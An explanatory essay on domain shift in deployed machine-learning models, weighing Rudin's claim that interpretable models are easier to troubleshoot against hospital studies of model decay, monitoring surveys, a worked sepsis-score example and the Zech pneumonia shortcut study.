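# Domain shift and the long-term cost of troubleshooting opaque models in deployment

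## The claim and the terms it uses

Domain shift, also called dataset shift or distribution shift, is any difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. Such a model is a formula fitted to past cases. A bank, for instance, fits one to old loans and their outcomes and then applies it to new applicants. If the applicants or the economy change, or the bank starts recording income differently, the predictions can go wrong even though the formula has not changed since it passed its tests.

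Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, holds that troubleshooting is far easier with an interpretable model, one whose workings people can follow, than with an opaque model or "black box", whose workings they cannot. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) write that problems arise when the data change and users cannot troubleshoot the model in real time, and that troubleshooting is "much harder with black box models than interpretable models". They make this claim in one sentence of the introduction, where they cite no source for it and report no experiment that tests it.

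*Ethical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence to Select Embryos in In Vitro Fertilization* (Afnan, Rudin and colleagues, 2021) gives a fuller version of the reasoning. Fertility clinics have begun to use models that use images of embryos to pick the one most likely to implant. Suppose a technician changes a camera setting, and the model starts to match an embryo to a training example of a completely different shape. A clinician who could see the comparison might catch the mistake at once. With an opaque model, the fault may go unnoticed until clinics report disappointing success rates. This is a thought experiment, and Afnan and colleagues did not measure how long anyone took to find such a fault.

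Rudin still held this view in an August 2026 interview, AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*. She traced it to her work on New York's power grid, where an opaque model suggested repairs that made no sense and a simple one let the engineers find faults in both the model and the data. The 2021 sentence, however, is about models already in use, not models being built. She does accept opaque models where mistakes do little harm or where a person can correct the output afterwards, as with the outline of an organ on a scan. For large language models, she says nobody yet knows what interpretability would mean. So the claim is mainly about predictions that feed into serious decisions, such as who gets a loan or bail and which patient gets treated.

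### Kinds of domain shift

Write X for the inputs (income, age, symptoms) and Y for the outcome (default, disease). The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the frequency of every combination of the two. With P for the training data and P′ for the data in use, domain shift means that P(X, Y) ≠ P′(X, Y), which is also the definition in *Shift Happens* (2021). The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

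P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

P(Y | X) is the probability of each outcome given the inputs, and P(X | Y) is the distribution of inputs for each outcome. The main kinds of shift differ in which factor of the joint distribution P(X, Y) changes.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not. For example, a lender advertises at universities and its applicants get younger, but a 22-year-old with a given income and credit record repays as often as before. If a model had learned P(Y | X) correctly for every possible applicant, its estimates would still be correct after the shift. The shift causes more errors when the training data included few young applicants and the model's estimates for them were already poor.

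Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X | Y) stays the same. For example, flu becomes more common in winter, but its symptoms stay the same. Suppose a certain pattern of symptoms is eight times as common in people with flu as in people without it. If 5% of a clinic's visitors have flu in autumn, a visitor with that pattern has a 30% chance of having it. If 20% have flu in winter, the chance is 67%, but a model trained in autumn will still give 30%. This is easy to correct with Bayes' theorem if the new frequency of flu is known.

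Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, P(Y | X). In a recession, for example, applicants with the same income and record default more often than before. Definitions vary. The flu example also changes P(Y | X), from 30% to 67%, so a definition that counts every such change would include label shift. *Shift Happens* separates the two by reserving the term "concept shift" for cases in which P(X) or P(Y) stays the same.

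Real cases don't always fit the definitions neatly. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives an example of covariate shift in which wages rise across a country and a model that rates people by income slowly fails. This is covariate shift only if a given income still implies the same risk of default. If prices have risen too, the same salary buys less, and the relation between income and default risk has probably changed. Several shifts can also happen together, and *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* conjectures that they do more often than not.

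Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), covariate shift and label shift can be impossible to tell apart from the data. For example, a clinic might suddenly see more feverish patients because flu is spreading (label shift), or because it has opened a fever desk that draws feverish people from elsewhere (covariate shift). Until the test results come back, both explanations can fit the same records.

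*Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* distinguishes temporal drift, which is change over time, from setting drift, which occurs when a model is used in a different place from the one that supplied its training data. A model that moves from a university hospital to a rural one meets shifted data on its first day, but the new hospital can test it beforehand. Temporal drift happens after those tests, often without warning, and is the kind that creates a long-term maintenance cost. It can be slow, like rising life expectancy, or abrupt. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* gives examples that include a rapid fall in deaths from an infectious disease after a vaccination campaign and changes in measurement, such as a hospital's replacement of paper records with electronic ones.

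### Opaque, interpretable and explained models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) defines a model as opaque if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend, as deep neural networks tend to be, or if it is proprietary. Her standard example of a proprietary model is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its calculation requires more than 130 factors, and outsiders cannot see the formula.

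A model can be simple and still be secret. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) describes how a lender could hide a short list of readable rules and still give each rejected applicant a true reason. If the rule is to refuse anyone with an income below 5,000, the lender can tell a rejected 19-year-old that the reason was having an income below 5,000 and being 20 or younger. The model does refuse everyone who fits that description, but the applicant doesn't learn that the rule applies at every age.

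The kind of opacity affects who can repair a model. If the model is secret but simple, the company that owns it can inspect it for the fault, while the bank or court that bought it has to wait for the company. If the model is too complicated to understand, the owner cannot read it either.

An interpretable model, for Rudin and colleagues, is one that obeys constraints, specific to its domain, that make it or its predictions easier for people to understand. In the usual set-up the developer looks for the model f that solves

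minimise (1/n) Σ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C · InterpretabilityPenalty(f), subject to InterpretabilityConstraint(f)

The zᵢ are the n training cases, and the first term is the average error on them. The constant C sets how much accuracy the developer would give up for a more readable model. For a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in predictions, the penalty can be the number of end points. Another constraint might require that predicted risk never falls as the number of past defaults rises. Readability depends on the subject. A loan model that uses five inputs is easy to follow, but an image classifier that used five pixels would make no sense. The definition also allows models that are only partly interpretable.

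A post hoc explanation leaves the opaque model in place and adds a separate account of its output, produced after training. This might be a simpler model that imitates the original or a ranking of the inputs that counted most. Rudin points out that the explanation cannot match the original model perfectly, since a perfect match would make the original unnecessary. Anyone looking for a fault must then "troubleshoot two models rather than one". With a fully interpretable model, people read the calculation that makes the prediction.

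### Troubleshooting, and how a fault shows

Troubleshooting has three parts: detection is noticing that a deployed model is failing, diagnosis is finding the cause, and repair is correcting it. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows why they need separate treatment. A music-streaming service has a model that predicts which subscribers will leave, partly from how much they listen. One week the recorded listening drops, and an automatic check flags the drop.

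People may be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or the database step that matches users to their listening events may have failed and filled the gaps with zeros, in which case nobody's behaviour has changed. Both causes produce the same alert, but the first may call for retraining or recalibrating the model, and the second for repairing the database and leaving the model alone. The failed step also looks like concept shift, because many users with a recorded zero are still active and unlikely to leave.

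The size of a shift also does not indicate how much harm it does, because the harm depends on how the model uses each input. Leest and colleagues note that losing a whole group of columns might have little effect on a model, while a short delay in updating one other input might degrade it badly.

Detection also depends on what one measures. Discrimination is how well a model ranks cases by risk, and it is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Each case with the outcome is paired with each case without it, and the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the model gives the case with the outcome the higher score. For example, if two borrowers who defaulted had predicted risks of 0.8 and 0.4, and two who repaid had 0.6 and 0.2, the defaulter has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average,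 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. Of 100 borrowers with a predicted risk of 10%, about ten should default, and if twenty do, the model is underestimating the risk. A model can rank borrowers well and still be poorly calibrated. Halving all four predicted probabilities in the example above would change the calibration but leave the AUROC at 0.75.

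*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, which had nearly equal AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776 in a validation study of 2 million patients. QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. With a treatment threshold of 20% predicted risk, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

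Under pure label shift, the AUROC does not change, because it depends only on how the scores are distributed within each outcome group, and those distributions stay the same. But calibration fails, as the flu example showed, so a hospital that tracked only the AUROC would miss the problem.

Both measures need true outcomes, which arrive late. Label delay is the time between a prediction and learning its true outcome. A bank may confirm a fraud only after an investigation or a customer's complaint, and a loan default shows up months after the decision to lend. Suppose a lender scores 1,000 applications a month and learns each outcome after six months. If the model breaks on 1 January, the first outcomes that could show the fault arrive in July, after 6,000 faulty predictions. The words "real time" in the 2021 claim matter because they imply that a person who reads the model could see the fault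 before any outcome is known.

### The argument in four lines

The case against opaque models under domain shift comes to this:

1. Data change after training.
2. Repair requires knowing what changed and which part of the model it affects.
3. That takes longer to learn from an opaque model.
4. So opaque models spend longer faulty or switched off.

The first line is the least controversial, though how fast real models decay has to be measured. The third is central to Rudin's claim, and because it is about time, someone could in principle test it with timing data.

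Even if the third line is true, the size of the effect in the fourth depends on which part of troubleshooting is slow. In the lender example, diagnosis might take a day with an interpretable model and two weeks with an opaque one (the figures are invented). If lenders using either model have to wait 26 weeks for outcomes before they suspect anything, the opaque model is faulty for about 28 weeks and the interpretable one for about 26, a difference of only about two weeks. If reading the interpretable model lets a loan officer spot the fault in the first week, as the clinician does in the embryo example, the difference is about half a year. Much of the claim's practical importance therefore depends on how soon the fault is detected, even though the second and third lines are about diagnosis.

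A more direct objection to the second line is that an operator can skip diagnosis and refit the whole model to recent data. Where that restores performance, nobody needed to know what had changed. But refitting also has to wait for outcomes, and at the streaming service it would fit the model to the false zeros, so the model would go wrong again once an engineer fixed the database.

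## How deployed models decay and how late it is noticed

Hospitals are a good place to measure how much worse models get as data change after training, and how soon anyone notices. They record both the inputs a model received and what later happened to the patient.

### Four systems that nobody updated

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four prediction systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. System A predicts which inpatients will need intensive care within 24 hours. System B warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. System C supports diagnosis in outpatient clinics, mostly from laboratory results. System D uses CT and MR scans to estimate the risk of a bad outcome within 30 days. Together they made about 1.8 million predictions. Kopanitsa excluded any system whose operators had retrained it or moved its alert thresholds, so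 the results show how models perform without maintenance.

He compared each system's performance before launch with its performance in the first six months of use and in the months after that. He measured ranking by the AUROC. For calibration he used the slope and intercept of a regression that relates what happened to what the model predicted:

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk

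The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). If predictions match the observed frequencies, the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.71 and an intercept of 0, for example, patients with a predicted risk of 90% would have the outcome 83% of the time, and those with a predicted risk of 10% would have it 17% of the time. A negative intercept means the predicted risks are too high. With an intercept of −0.36 and a slope of 1, a predicted risk of 20% would correspond to an observed frequency of 15%.

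Each cell in the table gives the value before launch, in the first six months and afterwards.

| System | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (deterioration) | 0.82 → 0.81 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.88 → 0.71 | 0.02 → −0.18 → −0.36 |
| B (sepsis) | 0.80 → 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.86 → 0.69 | 0.01 → −0.21 → −0.41 |
| C (diagnosis) | 0.84 → 0.83 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.93 → 0.85 | −0.01 → −0.09 → −0.17 |
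| D (scans) | 0.86 → 0.83 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.95 → 0.89 | 0.00 → −0.08 → −0.19 |

All four systems got worse gradually. In Systems A and B, calibration failed first. During the first six months, their AUROCs fell by only 0.01, within the margin of error, while their calibration slopes dropped by 0.13. Someone who watched only the AUROC would have seen almost nothing wrong. The result does not depend on the cutoff Kopanitsa chose between early and later use. Averaged over the four systems, the slope was 0.08 lower in the first three months than before launch, and the AUROC was 0.01 lower. With a nine-month window, the differences were 0.14 and 0.03.

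Kopanitsa concludes that the systems consistently lost calibration before they lost ranking ability, but System D fits this poorly. Its AUROC fell by 0.03 in the first six months, when its calibration intercept had moved slightly but the confidence interval for its calibration slope (0.88 to 1.02) still included the ideal value of 1. In System C, the total fall in AUROC could be due to chance. The order is therefore clear in two of the four systems, and the other two give it weaker support or none.

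He then looked at which indicators accompanied the loss of calibration. Some described the patients' demographics and how often the outcome occurred. Others described the data feed, such as the share of expected inputs missing when the model made its prediction and how late the data arrived. He standardised the regression coefficients so that their sizes could be compared. A negative coefficient means the slope tended to be lower when the indicator was higher.

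Missing inputs had coefficients of −0.42, −0.38, −0.24 and −0.21 in Systems A to D. Late data had coefficients of −0.35, −0.27 and −0.23 in Systems A, B and D, but showed no clear association in System C. In System D, the strongest association was with changes in which inputs were available (−0.37). Demographics had coefficients between −0.03 and −0.06, none clearly different from zero. Changes in how often the outcome occurred had a modest association in Systems A and B (−0.18 and −0.16) and no clear association in the other two.

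In Systems A and B, the inputs that increasingly went missing depended on timing: recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and notes that staff had yet to complete. This resembles the streaming service whose database filled gaps with zeros. The patients may be much the same as before, but the model receives a poorer record of them, so the relation between the recorded inputs and the outcome changes. If most decay happens this way, the data feed often needs repair, and the model itself may be fine.

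The associations do not prove this. Missing inputs, delays and miscalibration all grew over the same period, so they would correlate even if none caused another. Kopanitsa partly addressed this problem by including time in the model that pooled the systems, and by checking whether changes in the data feed were followed by poorer performance one or two periods later. He reports that the feed changed before calibration did or at the same time. Each system also had at most 24 monthly observations, which is few for separating several causes.

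The study also has only one author and comes from one organisation. Because Kopanitsa anonymised the systems, outsiders cannot check the results against what they know of the products. He describes each system's data and purpose but not the kind of algorithm it used, so readers cannot tell whether readable models fared better than opaque ones. He warns against treating the rates of decline as universal, and presents the paper as a conceptual and methodological contribution more than a definitive evaluation of particular systems.

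### Models that held up better

Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, found much less decay. They built models to predict sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals, a community hospital and a heart and diabetes centre. They trained the models on older records and tested them on later ones, from 2018 to 2021 at the community hospital and from 2019 to 2021 at the heart centre.

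None of the six models showed a statistically significant change in AUROC between years, though the AUROC for sepsis at the heart centre rose from 0.974 to 0.984. Calibration did shift for sepsis and delirium at the community hospital and slightly for sepsis at the heart centre, but it remained stable for kidney injury at both.

The cause may lie partly in how the hospitals recorded outcomes. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues identified kidney injury by a rule based on laboratory values, but identified sepsis and delirium by the diagnosis codes that staff enter when a patient leaves. Coding habits change, and if doctors start coding delirium more often, a model will appear to underestimate it even if patients are no more confused than before. The researchers suggest this explanation but did not test it. They ruled out two other explanations, because shrinking the kidney-injury data or making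 the condition artificially rarer did not produce a similar shift.

A stable AUROC also hid a rise in sepsis alerts at the community hospital. Between 2018 and 2021, the share of cases that set off an alert rose from 11.9% to 17.2%, while the share of patients with sepsis stayed at 1.7%. That is 53 more alerts per 1,000 cases for the same number of septic patients, about 17. The researchers think alerts probably rose because patients' records had come to contain more observations. Alerts at the heart centre did not increase, although its records grew too.

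Despite this, the researchers found no loss of clinical usefulness using decision curve analysis, which subtracts the harm of false alerts from the benefit of true ones and weights the two according to the alert threshold. At the sepsis threshold, a predicted risk of 2.67%, one true alert is worth about 36 false ones (0.9733 / 0.0267), so 53 extra false alerts count about as much as missing one or two septic patients. Nurses might not agree, since the calculation leaves out any tendency to ignore alerts once there are too many.

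This study was a simulation on past records, not a test of models in live use. The researchers also scored patients at the end of their stay, when the record is fullest, which is easier than warning a ward in advance. Several of them worked for Dedalus, a company that develops such models. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that every model left without updates for a few years will deteriorate badly.

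In an older study, Vela and colleagues found degradation over time in 91% of 128 model–dataset pairs. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026), in *High Time for Pathology AI*, point out that this is not an estimate of how many pathology tools will degrade, and they treat decay as a risk rather than a certainty. The pairs came from several fields and were not a sample of products in use. One dataset that changes badly can count several times, once for each model fitted to it. The percentage also doesn't measure how large the losses were, and a small loss of accuracy may not matter to users. The result supports the claim that decay is common across kinds of data, but a hospital or bank can't use it to estimate the chance that its own model will fail.

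### Whether interpretable models decay less

Rudin's claim is about what happens once something has gone wrong, so it does not depend on interpretable models decaying more slowly. If they did, that would be a separate point in their favour.

There is no general reason to expect simple and opaque models to decay at different rates. Suppose a short scoring system and a neural network have both learned the correct probabilities from the training data. Under label shift, their errors grow by the same amount, since both sets of probabilities reflect the old frequency of the outcome. The same is true of concept shift. Under covariate shift, their errors can differ, because one model may have learned the relation better for the kinds of cases that have become common. The neural network may have picked up a pattern that the simple model was too rigid to represent, or it may have fitted noise. Missing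 inputs can also hurt either model more. A model with five inputs has fewer feeds that can break, but it probably depends more on each of them.

In *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) draw on earlier clinical studies to say that both regression and more advanced machine learning models are subject to decay. This does not establish which type decays more.

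They also report on two models in use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. One, LACE+, is a logistic regression that predicts whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days. Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs, so people can follow the calculation when the number of inputs is modest. After local calibration, the ratio of actual to predicted readmissions showed no significant trend for two and a half years, though it may have started to fall in the last year of the study.

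The other model, VSAIL, predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. It is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees and is hard to interpret as a whole. Davis and colleagues tracked how many flagged patients staff would have to screen to find one true case. In the first year the monthly median was 19. The number jumped in February 2021, and the median from then on was 136. The hospital had just started applying the model to a much broader group of patients, and the figure for the original group was still 22. Most of the jump therefore came from the decision to screen a broader group, and someone who knew about that could explain it without looking inside the model.

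These two cases cannot settle the comparison, because the models predict different things and Davis and colleagues judged them by different measures. The German models were transformers, a type of neural network, and their ranking held for three or four years. It seems that both readable and opaque models can stay stable for years, and that this evidence favors neither. The case for interpretable models therefore has to rest on how easily people can find and fix faults.

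### Why people notice late

Label delay is the most obvious obstacle, and it varies a lot even within one organisation. In Kopanitsa's study, outcomes usually became known after one to three days for System A and three to 14 days for System B. The delay was seven to 30 days for System D and two to eight weeks for System C, which needs a confirmed diagnosis. System C made 96,000 predictions over the study, or roughly 4,000 to 5,300 a month. With an eight-week delay, it would make 7,000 to 10,000 predictions between the start of a fault and the first outcome that could reveal it.

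The first outcomes may also be too few to show decay, because performance varies from month to month by chance. Kopanitsa found more of this variation with shorter time windows, especially for systems that made fewer predictions. Davis and colleagues note that detection is even harder for small hospitals, which may not have enough patients to tell decay from noise.

Decay can persist even when labels arrive quickly. System A's outcomes were available within three days, yet its slope averaged 0.88 in the first six months and 0.71 after that. With more than a million predictions, someone who regularly recalculated the slope could probably have seen the decline within months. Kopanitsa did not study how the organisation responded, so it is unclear when or whether staff noticed.

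With delays this short, a difference in diagnosis time, if there is one, would matter more in acute care than it did for the lender that waits 26 weeks for outcomes. If a hospital detects a fault after two weeks, and diagnosis takes a day with an interpretable model and two weeks with an opaque one (the same invented figures), the opaque model is faulty for nearly twice as long.

A second obstacle is that a model can change the outcomes that people later use to judge it. Suppose an early-warning system gives 100 patients a 40% risk of deteriorating. Without early treatment, 40 of them would deteriorate. Doctors respond to the alerts and prevent half of these cases, so only 20 patients deteriorate. The model was right, but the recorded outcomes make it look as if it overestimated the risk by a factor of two. If the hospital recalibrated the model to these outcomes, the predicted risks would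 fall, and some patients who need early treatment might no longer trigger an alert.

Kopanitsa discusses this problem but does not model it, and it could affect his own results. The intercepts of all four systems became negative, meaning that predicted risks were too high, but alerts that prevented cases would produce the same pattern. Some evidence against this as the main cause is that the frequency of the outcome hardly changed in Systems A and B (8.7 to 9.1% and 6.4 to 7.0%), whereas alerts that prevented many cases should have lowered it. Davis and colleagues say that the late dip in the LACE+ ratio at Vanderbilt could likewise mean either that calibration had worsened or that the hospital had become better at preventing readmissions.

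Counting missing inputs and late data avoids both problems, because a hospital can do it as soon as the model makes a prediction. Davis and colleagues write, without giving an example, that clinicians may also notice a failing tool before performance monitoring does. This is close to what Rudin expects, but they do not limit the point to models that people can read.

All of this assumes that someone is monitoring the model. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) states that only 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored their models after implementation in 2024, and that most of these lacked continuous drift detection. The percentage comes from *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of an American Hospital Association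 survey, where it means something different.

Huang and colleagues give the figure for hospitals that had adopted machine learning, about three-quarters of their sample, and it appears to count only those that monitored all or most of their models. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, used the same survey and separated the answers. Of the hospitals with predictive models, 58% monitored all or most of them and 20% monitored some or a few, for a total of 79% after rounding. Another 18% did not know. If the hospitals that did not know are part of the same total, only about 3% said they did no monitoring. The survey measures that Huang and colleagues describe do not include continuous drift detection.

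The situation is therefore better than the quotation suggests, but it is hard to say how much better. In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, the survey asked hospitals what proportion of their predictive models they had evaluated with their own data, including through monitoring after implementation. A hospital might reasonably have counted a model as evaluated if it checked the model once after launch, or if it tracked only the AUROC, which would have missed the early decay in Systems A and B. The answers are also self-reported, and the 44.7% of hospitals that did not complete the survey were more often small, rural and independent. Huang and colleagues weighted the results to allow for this, but weighting cannot correct for differences that they did not measure.

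Using a later round of the survey, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI in 2025, but they give no rate of monitoring.

Responsibility is another weak point. In the 2024 survey, Chang and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals with predictive models made more than one group accountable for evaluating them. Hospitals named IT staff least often, at 41%, although IT staff are probably best placed to notice when laboratory results start to arrive late. Huang and colleagues report that the share of hospitals that did not know who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. These hospitals may not know whom to call when a model fails.

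## Why a fault is harder to trace in an opaque model

The drop in recorded listening at the streaming service had two possible causes, and other alerts can have more. Suppose a hospital's sepsis model sets off twice as many alerts in May as it did in April. There are at least four possible explanations:

- A broken input: the laboratory has started to send its results in a different unit.
- A new population: the hospital has opened a cancer ward, and more of its patients really are at high risk.
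- A changed relation: doctors have begun to use a drug that harmlessly raises one of the blood values in the model, so a high value no longer means what it did.
- A software error: an engineer set the wrong alert threshold during an update.

Raising the alert threshold would reduce alerts in all four cases, but if the cancer ward is the cause, it would also suppress alerts for patients who need treatment.

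In interviews for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), engineers who run models for companies described a long series of one-off bugs with unpredictable causes but similar symptoms. One engineer recalled a bug that was "impossible to discover" once the model was in use, because it would have lowered accuracy only slightly.

### A score that people can read

An invented score illustrates the advantage of a model that people can read. It gives 3 points for lactate above 2 mmol/L, 2 points for fever and 1 point for age over 65, and it triggers an alert at 4 points. Lactate often builds up in the blood of severely ill patients. Suppose 10% of patients have high lactate, 20% have a fever and 40% are over 65, and that these are independent.

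Fever and age together give only 3 points, so an alert requires high lactate and at least one of the other two:

P(alert) = 0.10 × (1 − 0.80 × 0.60) = 0.10 × 0.52 = 0.052

The chance that a patient has no fever and is not over 65 is 0.80 × 0.60, so the score sets off an alert for 52 patients in 1,000.

Now the laboratory switches from mmol/L to mg/dL, which makes each lactate value about nine times as large, so a healthy 1 becomes 9. Every patient is above 2 and gets the lactate points, so the chance of an alert is 1 × 0.52, or 520 patients in 1,000.

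Someone who knows the rule can narrow this down from the number of alerts alone. No patient can reach 4 points without the lactate points, so there can't be more alerts than patients with high lactate, normally 100 in 1,000. An increase in fever or age therefore couldn't produce 520 alerts. Either the lactate item has gone wrong or the software is not applying the rule. Checking one alert shows that the lactate item is at fault, because the patient, a 70-year-old with no fever, is sitting up and eating lunch despite a recorded lactate of 9 mmol/L, which should mean grave illness.

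A list of the reasons behind each alert would be less useful than the rule, because a monthly tally of those reasons would show the same percentages before and after the switch. In both periods, every alert included the lactate points and 38% included fever (20 of 52 before, 200 of 520 after).

A user of an opaque score with the same three inputs sees only that alerts have risen from 52 to 520. The cause could be an epidemic or a wrong threshold, since alerting at 1 point instead of 4 would give 568 alerts in 1,000. The user could enter made-up patients, changing one value at a time and watching the output. With three inputs this takes minutes, but with 200 inputs there are far more values and combinations to try.

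### When a check on the inputs is enough

The unit change is also easy to catch without reading the score. A program that compares this month's typical lactate value with last month's would detect a jump from about 1 to about 9, and this check works equally well with an opaque model.

Such tools already exist. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, describes TensorFlow Data Validation as an example of mature support for this kind of check. The tool learns what the data normally look like and flags anomalies. So a cheap alternative exists for the fault that best illustrates the advantage of a readable score.

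Monitoring only helps if someone has set it up. *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) cites a global survey of 188 practitioners, which found that most models in production had no monitoring and that existing monitoring tended to cover inputs.

An input check also doesn't show which changes matter to the model. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) describes an interview with an organisation that could compute how much each input was drifting but wanted to compare this with "which features are impacting the model a lot". In the three-item score, anyone can see that lactate supplies half of the 6 possible points and that no alert happens without it.

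Both methods miss some faults. Suppose a new treatment makes fever a poorer sign of sepsis, while the share of patients with a fever stays at 20%. The inputs look normal, the rule has not changed, and the score still sets off 52 alerts per 1,000 patients. Twelve of those 52 patients have high lactate but are not over 65, so they get an alert only because of their fever (0.10 × 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.012). Perhaps six of the 12 used to have sepsis and now only two do. Nobody can see this until the diagnoses arrive, and even then a fall from six to two in one month could easily be chance.

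A doctor who had read about the treatment might suspect the fever item sooner. But the doctor would only need to know that the model uses fever, and the owner of an opaque model could disclose that by publishing its list of inputs.

A readable score can reveal software errors that an input check misses. If an engineer mistakenly sets the alert threshold to 1 point, the inputs are all correct, but anyone who adds up a patient's points can see that the alert should not have happened. Engineers with an opaque model can get much of the same protection by keeping a file of test patients and comparing the model's outputs before and after each update.

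The table sets out what each method can expose in this example.

| Type of fault | Reading the score | Checking the inputs | Comparing predictions with outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken input (lactate in mg/dL) | Exposes it | Exposes it | Shows many false alerts, but late |
| New population (more patients with high lactate) | Shows why alerts rose | Shows that lactate rose | Shows whether the predictions still hold |
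| Changed relation (fever predicts less) | Does not expose it | Does not expose it | Exposes it |
| Software error (wrong threshold) | Exposes it | Does not expose it | Shows many false alerts, but late |

The example also favors interpretable models. The deduction about lactate worked because a person could keep the whole rule in mind, but few real interpretable models have only three items. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) point out in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* that a linear model with many variables or a tree with many branches can be hard to follow even though nothing in it is hidden.

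### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the outcome in the training data but has little to do with what the developers wanted the model to detect. Simple models can rely on shortcuts too, but only through inputs that someone chose to include. A neural network that receives a raw image can build its own features from the pixels, including ones that no developer thought of.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied this with 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of X-rays labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The researchers trained one neural network on Mount Sinai's images, one on the NIH's and one on both. They kept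 some patients back for testing and used the Indiana images only as an outside test.

The network trained on data from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on new patients from the two hospitals combined. Its AUROC was 0.815 in Indiana. It was also much lower on each training hospital separately, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

The high combined figure came largely from differences between the hospitals. In nearly three-quarters of the patient pairs used to calculate the AUROC, the patient with pneumonia was from Mount Sinai and the one without was from the NIH, so a model could rank them correctly just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues checked this with a simple model that ignored the images and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate, which achieved an AUROC of 0.861.

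The researchers trained a network to recognise which hospital an image came from, and it correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai.

To test whether the pneumonia models used this information, the researchers built five datasets of 20,000 patients each, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. In every dataset, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but they varied how the cases were divided between the two hospitals.

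| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC on new patients from both | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The model did about as well in Indiana as at home when the rates were equal, but when they were unequal, it did better at home and significantly worse in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the differences within the last column could be due to chance. But the gap between the two AUROC columns is statistically significant in all four unequal datasets.

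This kind of fault is hard to trace because it has no single location. Technicians place a metal marker on the patient to show left and right, and the network that identified hospitals had learned to recognise it. Covering the marker would not have been enough. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Their model had 6,963,081 parameters, and they describe the available methods for finding which features drive its predictions as inexact.

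The study compared different hospitals, but the same fault could develop over time within one. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

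Suppose a pneumonia model had learned to associate the emergency department's machines with lower risk, a possibility Zech and colleagues did not test. If the hospital replaced those machines with the type used on the wards, the model would predict higher risks for emergency patients even though their lungs were no different. The purchasing department would know about the new machines but would have no reason to connect them with pneumonia predictions.

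The study supports Rudin's claim that opaque models can hide the reasons for their predictions, but the researchers found this shortcut without reading the model, by comparing hospitals, looking at images and changing the training data. To do so, they first had to suspect that the hospital was affecting the predictions, then train new models to test this. They did not build an interpretable model for comparison, so the study can't show that one would have avoided the shortcut or been as accurate.

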